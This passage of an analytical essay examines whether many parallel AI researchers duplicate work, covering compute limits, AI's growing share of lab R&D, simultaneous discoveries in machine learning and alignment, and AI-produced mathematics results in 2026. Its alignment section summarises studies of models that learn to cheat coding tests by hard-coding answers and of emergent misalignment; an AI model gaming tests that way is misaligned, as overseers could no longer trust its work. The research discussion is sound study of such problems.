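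The maximum gain is roughly 1 divided by twice the current rate of multiples, so it also depends heavily on how one counts them. A rate of 5 percent gives a maximum of about 10, 2 percent gives about 25, and the 0.02 percent rate from patent interferences would give 2,500. This range is too wide to use the 17 as a forecast.

In this model, Forethought's λ of 0.6 would require 40 percent of discoveries to be multiples, far more than most surveys find. Either Forethought is too pessimistic about research at today's scale, or most of the loss from parallel work comes from something other than finding the same result twice.

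### What happens when the assumptions change

The most unrealistic assumption is that the pool of results is fixed, since discoveries bring new results within reach. The pool still limits how many discoveries the field can make in a year, but that limit rises from year to year. If the original researchers find 59 results a year from a pool of 1,000, and each discovery adds two results to the pool, then a field with 100 times the researchers makes 17 times as many discoveries as before in the first year, 32 times as many in the second, and 52 times as many in the third.

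This makes the length of a round of research very important. AI systems might write up a result and start on the next one within minutes, but Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. If the next discovery depends on the outcome of such a run, extra researchers can't make that discovery happen sooner.

Trammell's model generalises this point by adding "parallelization technology", which covers anything that lets more researchers work usefully at once, such as better simulators or software for coordinating teams of AI agents. If this technology improves as fast as the supply of research labour grows, the usual forecasts hold. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, progress still explodes, only later. If it improves more slowly still, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely. Trammell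 doesn't claim to know which will happen, and says researchers have barely studied the question.

Results also differ in popularity. Suppose that 100 of the 1,000 results each attract eight times as many researchers as each of the other 900, and that 3 percent of discoveries are again multiples. A hundred times as many researchers then find 33 times as many results, rather than 17 times. But they find only nine times as many of the popular results, because those run out. If researchers are good at recognising which results matter, most of the extra discoveries are the less valuable ones.

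Coordination has a limited benefit, mainly in the middle of the range, before the pool of results runs out. If coordination gave each researcher a different result to work on, ten times as many researchers would find about ten times as much, rather than 7.7 times. A hundred times as many would still find only 17 times as much, because coordination can't add results to the pool.

Copies of the same AI model could do much worse than agents that choose at random. If all the copies in each group of ten always made the same choice, 100 times as many agents would find only 7.7 times as much. Trammell thinks today's AI systems are much less diverse than a human team of the same size, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects AI systems to become more diverse, because neural networks are much easier to change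 than brains.

In *Could AI slow science?*, Narayanan and Kapoor worry that more output could reduce progress. The number of papers published each year rose about 500-fold between 1900 and 2015, while by their reading progress stayed constant or slowed. One explanation they offer is that scientists can read only so many papers, so when many more are published, attention shifts towards work that is already famous. AI might increase the number of papers further and make researchers' ideas more alike.

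Their evidence doesn't settle the value of λ. Slow progress despite more papers could also mean that ideas have become harder to find, which is represented by φ in Jones's equation. Narayanan and Kapoor think this can only partly explain the slowdown, since new tools and new fields keep creating easy problems. Some of their evidence also relies on the disruption index, which has problems of its own. Still, crowding of this kind would make λ fall faster than in the illustration, where researchers at least spread out at random.

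### Computing power for experiments

Researchers need computing power to run experiments. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that computing power came up as a possible limit in 11 interviews and data in 5. Some researchers saw computing power as an engineering problem that more investment would solve, while others thought physical limits could prevent explosive growth.

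Forethought assumes that labour and computing power contribute equally to software progress, and that more of one can partly make up for less of the other. With computing power fixed, 100 times the labour then gives at most 10 times the progress, even with no duplication. With λ at 0.6, the same increase in labour gives 4 times the progress. In this example, the shortage of computing power therefore reduces the gain by a factor of 10, and duplication reduces it by a further factor of 2.5.

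Researchers interviewed for *AI 2027* gave a more hopeful estimate, that having a tenth of the computing power would slow their progress by 40 percent. If so, ten times as many researchers sharing the same computers would make six times as much progress before subtracting duplicated work, compared with about three times under Forethought's assumption. But researchers who have never worked under such a restriction may predict its effect poorly.

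Chan and colleagues leave computing power out of their calculation. If labour contributes only half of the research input, their central estimates of r fall from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.6 and 0.95, and progress no longer accelerates. Forethought still estimates a median r of 1.2. It starts from 1.4 for computer vision, doubles that because better AI systems are more capable as well as more numerous, and raises it again for improvements made after the main training run. It then lowers the figure to account for fixed computing power and for returns that get worse over time. The doubling is the largest upward step and relies on small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity. It seems to me a bigger source of disagreement than λ.

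Better experimental methods could relax the limit. Researchers can already use small training runs to predict some results of larger ones. If AI systems get much better at this, the same computers could support many more AI systems. But Chan and colleagues, who call the evidence mixed, report that on the available data an explosion is impossible if useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs.

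### How much research AI already does

AI now does a substantial share of the research at the companies that build it. Chan and colleagues report that Anthropic's AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March. Anthropic based this estimate on ratings by its own models. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80 percent of the company's approved code, up from low single digits in January 2025.

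OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures running time instead. In mid-August, the company's research organisation used 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Before June, the agents' total had been lower than the humans'. The median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, although available computing power had also grown.

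People still chose the priorities. Very little of the text OpenAI's agents produced was high-level planning, and in the previous six months people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Human direction may limit duplication for now, since a researcher who starts four agents will normally give them different things to do. But it also makes current data weak evidence of what agents would do if they chose their own problems.

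The best outside evidence on the overall pace comes from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems and spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI. The estimated pace ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the previous one depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times if the estimate includes models from other companies. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

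*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also saw no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would stop progress from accelerating further. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) This is evidence against an immediate limit, but a field with a fixed pool and 3 percent multiples would look much the same at this stage. Quadrupling its researchers would still give about 3.7 times as many results, and the sharp slowdown would come only after a much larger increase.

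These figures don't give a reliable estimate of λ. OpenAI's agents bring its total working time to about 4.1 times the human time, and if that had doubled the pace of progress, λ would be about 0.5. But the doubling happened at Anthropic, an hour of an agent's time isn't equivalent to an hour of a researcher's, and computing power was growing too.

Trammell proposes an experiment that would avoid these problems. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined task, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure how much progress each group makes in a fixed period. Giving every group the same starting point and amount of time would separate the inefficiency of working in parallel from the growing difficulty of the problem. The researchers could also count what share of the distinct successful ideas only one agent had found. If that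 share were 80 percent and repetition were the only inefficiency, 1 percent more agents should produce about 0.8 percent more distinct ideas. A smaller gain would mean that the agents were losing time to something else, such as coordinating their work or waiting for experiments to finish.

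## 2017 to 2025: simultaneous results in machine learning and in alignment research

The natural way to compare capabilities research with alignment research is to count simultaneous discoveries in both. One researcher has tried this for machine learning, but there is apparently no such count for alignment, only individual cases.

### A count of conference papers

Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, searched 36,113 papers submitted from 2017 to 2025 to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. Huang used the method that Kim and colleagues had applied to physics, which looks for papers that later authors use in the same way. It produced 483,809 similar pairs, nearly all of them meaningless, because most ICLR papers have few citations from other ICLR papers. One of the closest matches paired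 a paper on representing networks with one on least-squares regression. Huang then removed pairs with a shared author, pairs in which either paper had fewer than three citations from other ICLR papers, and papers that fitted no topic. That left 162 pairs, and in only four of them were both papers on the same topic.

Four pairs are at most eight papers, or 0.02 percent of the total. That count can't support Huang's conclusion that simultaneous discoveries are an order of magnitude rarer in AI than in physics. Huang treats only one same-topic pair as confirmed, and judging by their titles, the two papers don't report the same discovery. One is about the measurements a robot needs for fitting tasks, and the other is a benchmark for safe robotic handling.

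The test for confirming a pair can also exclude genuine ones. As evidence of independence, it requires that neither paper cites the other, but authors who learn of a rival usually say so in print. Kim's group used such acknowledgements to identify independent discoveries in physics.

ICLR 2017 included a multiple that would fail this test. Neural networks learn through many small adjustments, which is difficult when part of the network makes an all-or-nothing random choice. On 2 November 2016, Chris Maddison and two colleagues posted a smooth approximation to such choices. Eric Jang and two colleagues posted the same one the next day under a different name. Jang's paper cites Maddison's and describes it as an independent discovery. Both groups combined a known way of sampling from categories with a known way of training through randomness. Both also included people who worked for Google or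 its subsidiary DeepMind, so they shared more than the published literature.

Huang's best explanation for a low rate is that AI researchers post preprints long before a conference. Others working on the same idea then read the preprint and cite it, so their papers count as follow-ups instead of multiples. Suppose there is an 8 percent chance each year that a rival finishes a given result. If a group takes eighteen months to get the result and another six to release the paper, there is a 15 percent chance that a rival finishes in that time. If the group takes six months and posts immediately, the chance is 4 percent. A field of these faster groups would have about a quarter as many multiples as an equally crowded field of the slower ones.

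Many people in machine learning think the field is very crowded. *Position* (2024), which argues for publishing negative results, says that even in specialised areas, people are bound to study the same problems and reach similar conclusions. It reports that the field passed 4,000 papers a month in 2023. *Is machine learning in a period of multiple discovery?* begins with the same impression, but its only data are a plot of Wikipedia's list of multiple discoveries, and its author calls the plot inconclusive.

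Searching for similar text would be an unreliable way to find duplicated research. *More of the same?* (2026) compared papers in eight fields, including machine learning, with papers from the previous five years. The share of text that matched an earlier paper tripled, from 0.43 percent in 2015–2020 to 1.34 percent in 2025, and authors cited the matching paper only about one time in twenty. Some of the matching text may reflect duplicated research, but two groups that write with the same AI model could also produce similar sentences about different ideas.

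### Reasoning models

The best-known recent case in capabilities research is from 20 January 2025, when two Chinese companies released reasoning models, DeepSeek's R1 and Moonshot AI's Kimi k1.5. Both companies had used reinforcement learning, rewarding a language model for correct final answers until it learned to reason at length. Both reported that they didn't need more elaborate methods, such as scoring each step or searching through a tree of partial solutions.

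DeepSeek and Moonshot shared an important input, OpenAI's September 2024 announcement that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked, although OpenAI kept the details secret. In November the Allen Institute for AI published a version of the reward scheme. DeepSeek and Moonshot used different training algorithms, which makes it less likely that one copied the other. Their identical release date is weak evidence of anything, since rivals often time their announcements around each other's.

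This multiple shows how quickly several groups can reproduce a result once they know it is possible. It is much weaker evidence of how many groups would have tried the method without OpenAI's announcement.

### Inoculation prompting

Alignment research has an unusually well-documented case of simultaneous discovery from October 2025. Models trained on flawed examples tend to learn the flaws. Two groups found the same odd remedy, which was to ask for the bad behaviour in the training prompts and then leave out the request when people use the model.

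In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on programs that cheat by hard-coding the answer to a test. When the training prompts asked for code that would pass only that test, the model learned to cheat less. With two of the four prompts, it also wrote correct programs more often than before training. In a paper also titled *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalised Spanish. When the training data included an instruction to speak Spanish, the model later answered in English but still often used capitals. Both groups suggest that if the prompt already produces a behaviour, training puts less pressure on the model to adopt that behaviour in general.

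Wichers and colleagues write in their acknowledgements that they found they were testing the same idea as Tan's group. According to *Inoculation prompting*, which announced both papers, the groups learned this too late to merge their projects but early enough to coordinate the name and the release. The names and dates match because the groups coordinated them, so a historian who relied on that match would misjudge how close the race was.

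Both papers also mention concurrent work by Ariana Azarbal and colleagues, who applied the idea to reinforcement learning. Azarbal and Wichers are co-authors on each other's papers. The two main groups also had some contact, as Tan's paper thanks Samuel Marks, who advised the Wichers project, for feedback. So this is probably a doublet rather than a triplet, and a less independent one than the acknowledgements alone suggest.

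Both groups could build on the same earlier results. In February 2025 a paper on "emergent misalignment", co-written by Tan, showed that training a model to write insecure code could make it behave badly in general. This didn't happen when the training prompts asked for insecure code for educational purposes, which is very close to inoculation prompting. Another group had prevented bad traits by artificially pushing a model towards them during training. About eight months after the February paper, the two groups had turned these results into a general method.

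The duplicate work was useful because one group alone would probably have believed its own result. In the discussion below the announcement, a member of Tan's group predicted, based on their own experiments, that inoculation would work much less well on data that mixed good and bad examples. Wichers replied that it had worked well on coding data in which half of the solutions were correct.

Two other alignment cases, both from 2023, are less clear examples of simultaneous discovery. In one, Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues in September, and Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic in October, used sparse autoencoders to break a language model's internal activity into parts that people can interpret. But Lee Sharkey, one of Cunningham's co-authors, had helped publish the approach in December 2022, so both groups could have read about it.

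The other case is activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a vector to its internal activity. Alex Turner and colleagues described it in May 2023, and Kenneth Li and colleagues published a version in June. Turner's group derived its vector from a pair of contrasting prompts, and Li's from many labelled true and false answers. Whether they made the same discovery depends on how broadly one defines it.

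### Do alignment researchers stack?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argues that alignment researchers don't "stack", meaning that quadrupling their number wouldn't cut the time needed to about a quarter. His examples are mostly theorists, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano. In his view, helpers might double one leader's speed, but each new researcher with the drive to lead starts a new direction, and none of them speeds up the others much. Soares says he has tried several ways to get leading researchers to work in the same direction and failed. He says this is because the space of possible approaches is very large and people can make progress only where they have an intuition to guide them.

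If Soares is right, multiples should be rare in this kind of work, because people aren't looking in the same places. But that wouldn't make the work easy to speed up. In his toy model, every approach would succeed after 30 years of study, so a hundred approaches pursued in parallel take as long as one. Measured by how much sooner the work finishes, λ is zero even though nobody duplicates anything. The earlier illustration, in which λ equals the share of singletons, doesn't allow for this because it assumes every researcher can finish a result within a year.

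Several people have replied that the toy model is too pessimistic. If the time each approach takes is random, more approaches make an early success more likely. With an exponential distribution and a mean of 30 years, the first of ten approaches succeeds after 3 years on average, which is as good as perfect stacking. But the gain is much smaller if each approach also has a minimum time. If each takes at least 15 years plus a random wait averaging another 15, the first of ten succeeds after 16.5 years on average, and the first of a hundred after just over 15.

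Others object that spreading out is sensible because most approaches will probably fail. If each has an independent 5 percent chance of working, trying ten gives a 40 percent chance that at least one works, and trying fifty gives a 92 percent chance. Even failed approaches help later researchers by showing them which ideas to avoid. Still others blame the culture of online alignment forums, where people enjoy reinventing ideas and get credit for it, whereas academic reviewers make authors build on earlier work. If they are right, researchers with different incentives could build on each other's work.

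Logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them, is often proposed as an alignment singleton. One admirer judges that nobody else was close to it. Scott Garrabrant and four co-authors, including Soares, published it in 2016. It draws on older work that treats probabilities as betting odds, and on ways of combining the advice of many experts.

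That may well be true, but very few people were working on the problem. Suppose ten people each had a 5 percent chance of solving it. If anyone solved it, there would be a 79 percent chance that only one person did. We should expect most discoveries in a group this small to be made by only one person, even if its members are interchangeable.

Soares's description seems much less accurate for experimental alignment work. Two groups pursued inoculation prompting, for example, and others have since built on it. By September 2026, researchers had posted about inoculation adapters and about inoculating models earlier in training.

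### Why a lower rate would be ambiguous

Alignment is a much smaller field than capabilities research. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, an older source, roughly estimates that there are 300 alignment researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers. More recently, Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) reports that safety teams made up less than 5 percent of the staff at each of the five large AI companies it compares, and less than 1 percent at one of them. It also estimates that more than 500 people work on adjusting models' behaviour through ordinary training, which is more than the older estimate for the whole field. Some of the difference must come from who counts as an alignment researcher.

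A low rate of simultaneous discovery in alignment research could result from the field's small size, disagreement about which problems to work on, or harder problems. To see how similar these causes would look in the data, suppose each researcher picks one problem at random and has a fixed chance of solving it.

| Field | Researchers | Problems | Chance of success | Share of discoveries that are multiples | Multiples per 1,000 researchers | Multiples per 100 pairs of researchers on the same problem |
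|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20% | 9.7% | 17.5 | 3.5 |
| Fewer researchers | 250 | 1,000 | 20% | 2.5% | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Less agreement | 1,000 | 4,000 | 20% | 2.5% | 4.8 | 3.9 |
| Harder problems | 1,000 | 1,000 | 5% | 2.5% | 1.2 | 0.2 |

The smaller field, the more divided field and the field with harder problems all have the same share of multiples. Dividing the number of multiples by the number of researchers doesn't correct for a field's size, because a multiple needs two people working on the same problem, and the number of such pairs grows with the square of the number of researchers. A field with 300 times as many researchers and the same number of problems has about 90,000 times as many pairs.

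Dividing by the number of those pairs works much better. If each researcher has probability s of success, both members of a pair succeed with probability s². This is 4 percent when s is 20 percent and 0.25 percent when s is 5 percent, close to the values in the last column. Size and disagreement affect the number of pairs but hardly affect the rate per pair.

The reason a field has few multiples matters for a forecast only if AI researchers differ from the people already in the field. If they don't, ten times as many researchers would make about eight times as many discoveries in any of the three fields with few multiples. But copies of one model that prefer the same problems would lose the benefit of researchers spreading out, and a model that can't do the hard part of a problem would add nothing, however many copies work on it.

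### What a fair count would need

A fair count would start with a list of open problems that researchers in each field had named before anyone solved them. The list should include some problems that both fields recognise, such as how to stop coding models from cheating on tests. Companies want code that works, and alignment researchers worry about what else a model learns when it gets away with cheating. If teams from both fields had similar rates of multiples per pair on these shared problems, any difference between the fields on the rest of the list would more likely be due to the problems than to the researchers.

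The hardest part would be finding everyone who worked on each problem, including those who failed or gave up. ICLR makes this easier than most venues do because it publishes rejected submissions. Huang found that 71 percent of the 24,900 rejected papers never appeared anywhere else, so a count based only on later publications would miss them. For alignment, project lists from research fellowships could serve the same purpose, together with a survey like Hagstrom's about being scooped.

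For each possible simultaneous discovery, the groups would need to say when they got their first result and when they heard about each other's work. Experiment logs would be better evidence than publication dates, which groups can coordinate. Readers who didn't know which field was expected to have more simultaneous discoveries would then decide whether the results were the same. They would keep pairs of papers that cite each other as concurrent work.

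Such a count would also have to be large. If 3 percent of discoveries in one field were multiples and 1.5 percent in the other, the count would need about 1,500 discoveries from each field to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of significance. Arb Research's review of technical safety work for 2025 links to about 800 items, not all of them discoveries. A count for alignment would therefore have to cover several years, during which the field would change, and it would include very little of the theoretical work that Soares had in mind.

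## 2025 and 2026: what discoveries made by AI show

Language models have come much closer than any scientist to reading everything in a field, but in early 2025 this didn't seem to be enough to make discoveries. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who observed in April 2025 that models had memorised nearly every known fact and yet, as far as he knew, hadn't "made a single new discovery". Don Swanson had needed only 59 articles to connect fish oil with Raynaud's syndrome, so it was unclear why models that knew so much hadn't made similar connections.

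Gwern suggested two reasons in *LLM Daydreaming*. A model stops learning when its training ends, and it thinks only when someone gives it a task, whereas a person keeps thinking in the background. Gwern sketched a program to supply this background search. It would draw two concepts at random from a large store and ask a model for a non-obvious connection between them. A second model would then score the answer for novelty, coherence and usefulness. The best answers would go back into the store, where later draws could combine them with other concepts.

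This search is a computer version of Weitzman's plant breeding, and nearly all of its crosses are worthless too. Gwern guessed that the search might make a model up to 20 times as expensive to use and doubted that many people would pay that much for an occasional insight.

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (2026) reports in *Open No More* that on 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solve 372 major open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science. Because people had already posed these problems, the model never had to notice a promising question by itself, so it got around the gap that Gwern described without filling it.

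Anthropic has described how one such search went. In August 2026 a staff member who isn't a mathematician asked a research version of the company's model Claude to take "a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture connected with the distribution of prime numbers. Claude came up with 650 ideas, and none of them worked. When the staff member asked it to try again, it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 further instances of itself, which went much deeper into the problem. The result was a new lower bound, short of a proof. (A proof of the hypothesis, also made with AI, followed in November.)

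The two sessions produced 31 million tokens, or word fragments. If considering one random pair of ideas takes 1,000 tokens, 31 million are enough to cover every pair among about 250 ideas, far fewer than a working mathematician knows. A search this small can succeed only if the model is good at choosing where to look.

OpenAI's model failed to solve most of the problems it was given in October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the number of problems at about 4,000, which means the model solved around 9 percent, or 6 percent if we count only the 63 percent of results that settle the whole problem. The model had presumably seen most of the relevant literature for the problems it didn't solve, too. That counts against the simplest version of the argument from multiples, in which a system with all of a field's inputs quickly makes the discoveries. But the test was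 brief. The paper estimates that each result took an average of about three hours of ordinary computing, worth very roughly $100 to $1,000. A longer search might solve many more.

### One refutation from two companies

On 26 October 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed in 1999. ETH is about 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether any setting of n on-off switches meets every condition on a list, where each condition involves three switches. There are 2ⁿ settings to try. ETH states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, so the time required still grows exponentially with n.

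Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on the blog that Fortnow shares with Bill Gasarch, gives the running time of OpenAI's algorithm. For n switches and m conditions it is

(n + m)^O(1) × 2^O(n log log n / √log n)

The fraction log log n / √log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually falls below cn for any fixed c. But the fraction shrinks extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms, and ignoring the unknown constant, it equals 1 at about 65,000 switches and reaches one half only at 2²⁵⁶ switches. The algorithm matters for theory but won't help solve real 3-SAT problems.

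This is probably the clearest multiple that AI has produced so far. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) finds the same running time in both papers, including the square root. Both companies say their models found the algorithm on 16 October, and Anthropic adds that Claude needed 14 million tokens and no human input. The two results therefore match much more closely than Cook's and Levin's theorems did.

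Matching running times this unusual suggest that both models either used the same central idea or ran into the same obstacle. They don't prove that the methods match, since different methods can take the same time. Merge sort and heap sort, two standard ways of sorting a list, work quite differently, but both take about n log n steps.

Samoilova (2026), in a report for the Russian science magazine N + 1, writes that the discoveries were independent, but gives no evidence. The shared announcement date is weak evidence of independence, because a rumour that OpenAI had succeeded could have hurried Anthropic into publishing. The shared discovery date is stronger evidence, because such a rumour could hardly have prompted a search that succeeded on the same day.

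Pure coincidence also seems unlikely. If each company had been equally likely to find the algorithm on any day in a three-month period, the chance of both finding it on the same day would be about 1 in 90. A common cause seems more likely, and it could be an innocent one. OpenAI's release ten days earlier had shown that a model could settle famous questions in complexity theory, which gave both companies a good reason to try others. Records of who started each search, when, and with what instructions would show whether the release prompted them.

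The papers that followed the refutation of ETH suggest that more than a handful of people could have found it, although by the standards of the historical lists, 27 years without a refutation would suggest that hardly anyone could. Within two days Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs, and a month later *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler one still. These people already knew the answer, so they are not independent discoverers, but their proofs show that the refutation didn't need heavy machinery that only a few specialists could handle.

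A better explanation for the long wait may be that few people looked. By Anthropic's count, more than 800 papers assume ETH or a stronger hypothesis. A researcher who believes no such algorithm exists won't spend a year searching for one, so the number of attempts was probably tiny. With a model, an attempt costs a few hundred dollars, so it is worth making even when everyone expects it to fail. A similar case is the problem Scott Aaronson and Greg Kuperberg posed in 2007 about building quantum operations from a classical oracle. OpenAI's model answered it in October, and the answer was the opposite of what most experts expected.

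### The Navier–Stokes dispute

A public quarrel in September 2026 showed how hard it is to establish that discoveries were made independently when AI is involved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered $1 million for settling whether their solutions always stay smooth. On 8 September OpenAI published a proof that a fluid's speed can become infinite, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. The Straits Times' *OpenAI says it has cracked one of math's 'Millennium Problems'* (2026) reports that 10,000 AI agents took 88 hours to find the proof.

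*OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* (Howlett) describes rumours about where the proof came from, which began before the announcement. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) discusses the earlier human research and the argument over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, and says that OpenAI took up their method after hearing about their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work.

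Part of the dispute could not have arisen before language models. Buckmaster had used OpenAI's coding tool during the previous two months, which raised the question of whether the prompts had reached the model that found the proof. OpenAI says the prompts couldn't have influenced the model. Checking this would require OpenAI's records of what it used for training and when, and OpenAI is a party to the dispute. In the cocaine case, Freud, Koller and Königstein could at least question each other about who had said what.

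Buckmaster's complaint could matter even if OpenAI is right about the prompts and had never seen a page of the unpublished work. A rival that merely hears that a strong team considers one method promising learns which of many approaches deserves 10,000 agents. DeepSeek and Moonshot got much the same help from OpenAI when it announced that reinforcement learning on long reasoning worked. So even if nobody copied anything, the two efforts may not have been independent in the sense that matters here.

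It also isn't obvious that the two teams made the same discovery. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released their own proof, made with extensive help from AI. It shows that the speeds can become infinite with no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao describes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* (2026). A historian would count a doublet if the discovery is recorded as "blow-up in the Navier–Stokes equations", but two singletons if the theorems themselves are recorded.

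Rumours can also prompt researchers to publish unfinished work that would usually leave no public record. On 11 September, friends began texting Dor Minzer, an expert on the unique games conjecture at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, that OpenAI might be about to publish a proof of it. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on 'Unique Games' Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own to avoid being scooped. Anyone can now compare their result with the proof that OpenAI released.

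### Familiar tricks and a bizarre code

If AI mostly recombined published ideas, experts should recognise those ideas in its proofs, and sometimes they do. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collects what mathematicians wrote in the days after the October release. One of them, Roman Sauer, has a favourite trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave over long periods. Sauer had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work. OpenAI's model used the trick and both papers to solve two problems that Sauer considers as far apart as problems can be.

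This is very close to what Patel had asked for. The method was in print, and anyone who had read the two papers could have tried it on either problem, but apparently nobody had. Recognising all the parts of an idea doesn't make it obvious, and Sauer calls the solutions "deeply creative".

The pair of proofs that two groups got from GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra in July 2026 looks more routine. Both concern unclonable encryption, which uses quantum states to stop anyone from splitting a coded message into two usable copies. Just before the deadline, one researcher, Prabhanjan Ananth, remembered that he had seen the model's proposed scheme before. According to Scientific American, Anne Broadbent and collaborators had published essentially the same construction earlier that year. The new contribution was a proof that it had the stronger security people wanted, which Broadbent considered an obvious thing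 to look into in hindsight.

The proof of the unique games conjecture is different. Roughly, the conjecture states that it is extremely hard to find even a poor approximate solution to a certain problem about meeting many constraints at once. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) prints the messages that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, sent on the night of the release. Arguments in this area usually depend on a code, a redundant way of writing down a solution so that a few random checks will expose a false one. Moshkovitz knew the codes that people had tried, and the one in this proof was not among them. The proof "invents a completely new bizarre code", built by a recursive construction that Moshkovitz called alien.

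These are the first impressions of one expert, Moshkovitz, who found the paper almost unreadable without AI help. The proof also cites plenty of earlier work, often without explaining why it applies, so the invention is part of a framework that people had already built. Even so, if a leading specialist doesn't recognise the code, it is hard to describe it as two known ideas joined together. Aaronson similarly describes OpenAI's new method for multiplying matrices (large tables of numbers) as completely different from the approach behind decades of earlier records.

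Moshkovitz still suspects that the conjecture has another proof, based on a more natural code. If so, people might have proved the theorem within a few years, which would make it a forestalled multiple in Merton's sense, though perhaps no human would have come up with the bizarre code. People were probably closer to other October results. Aaronson mentions a question about the limits of shallow quantum circuits that many colleagues had been closing in on, and one about how far quantum algorithms can outdo randomised ones, where people had already narrowed the answer to an exponent between 3 and 4.

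In *Another Step Towards Optiland*, a 2026 post on the blog Computational Complexity, Fortnow predicts that AI alone won't find the new techniques needed to settle whether P equals NP, the central question of complexity theory. Fortnow also recalls thinking in 2022 that software able to fill in the details of an informal proof was a long way off. Less than five years later, models were finding the proofs themselves.

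### Which discoveries have sped up

Famous results are a poor guide to the overall pace, for the same reason that lists of famous multiples gave no rate. In August 2026, METR tried to measure the pace by collecting long-running public records of discoveries and looking for a change in slope around the start of the year. It found a sharp acceleration in software vulnerabilities, some acceleration in mathematics, and no clear acceleration in optimisation, the search for faster or more efficient algorithms.

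| Public record | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities in cURL (data-transfer software) | 9 | 36 by 24 June |
| Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL (encryption software) | 6 | 39 by 5 August |
| Vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August |
| Vulnerabilities in Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August |
| New preprints in combinatorics, per month | 368 on average | 743 in July |

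AI discovered at least 18 of the 39 OpenSSL vulnerabilities. Only 11 percent of the Firefox vulnerabilities are credited to AI in the records, so either many finders don't mention using it or something else also increased the count. The extra discoveries may be less important on average. The security firm VulnCheck found that recorded vulnerabilities rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while those that attackers were known to have exploited rose 10 percent. In cURL, the vulnerabilities AI found were more often low in severity than the others.

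For mathematics, METR used lists of open problems drawn up in advance, which avoids choosing problems after seeing which ones AI could solve. One list, by the mathematician Ben Green, has about 100 entries. Mathematicians settled 13 of them from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. Three more results followed in the first months of 2026, two of them with AI, although one settled only half of an entry. At the earlier rate, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of three or more results in that time, so METR was right to call the evidence weak.

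AI has barely changed how quickly optimisation records improve. Programmers have improved the chess engine Stockfish by about 50 rating points a year since 2013, and the only change for which a language model is credited made the program 0.6 percent faster. In two public contests to train small neural networks as quickly as possible, AI contributed to some of the recent records, including one that cut a time of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, but the records as a whole didn't start falling faster. Those contests are small-scale capabilities research, so they are the part of METR's data most relevant to forecasts of AI improving AI.

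Several of these conclusions went out of date within weeks. METR's note counts one solved Millennium Prize problem, the Poincaré conjecture, which Grigori Perelman proved in 2002 and 2003. AI has since settled Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. The release of 372 solutions and the refutation of ETH also came after the note, and "some acceleration" is no longer an accurate description of progress in mathematics.

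One of the seven optimisation records, the exponent in the number of steps needed to multiply two n × n matrices, changed as well. Six human improvements after 2010 had lowered the exponent from 2.3737 to 2.3713, and METR saw no sign of acceleration. In October OpenAI's model lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about 50 times as large as those six combined. This is a theorem about very large matrices and won't make today's computers faster, so it is more like the other results in mathematics than like a better chess engine.

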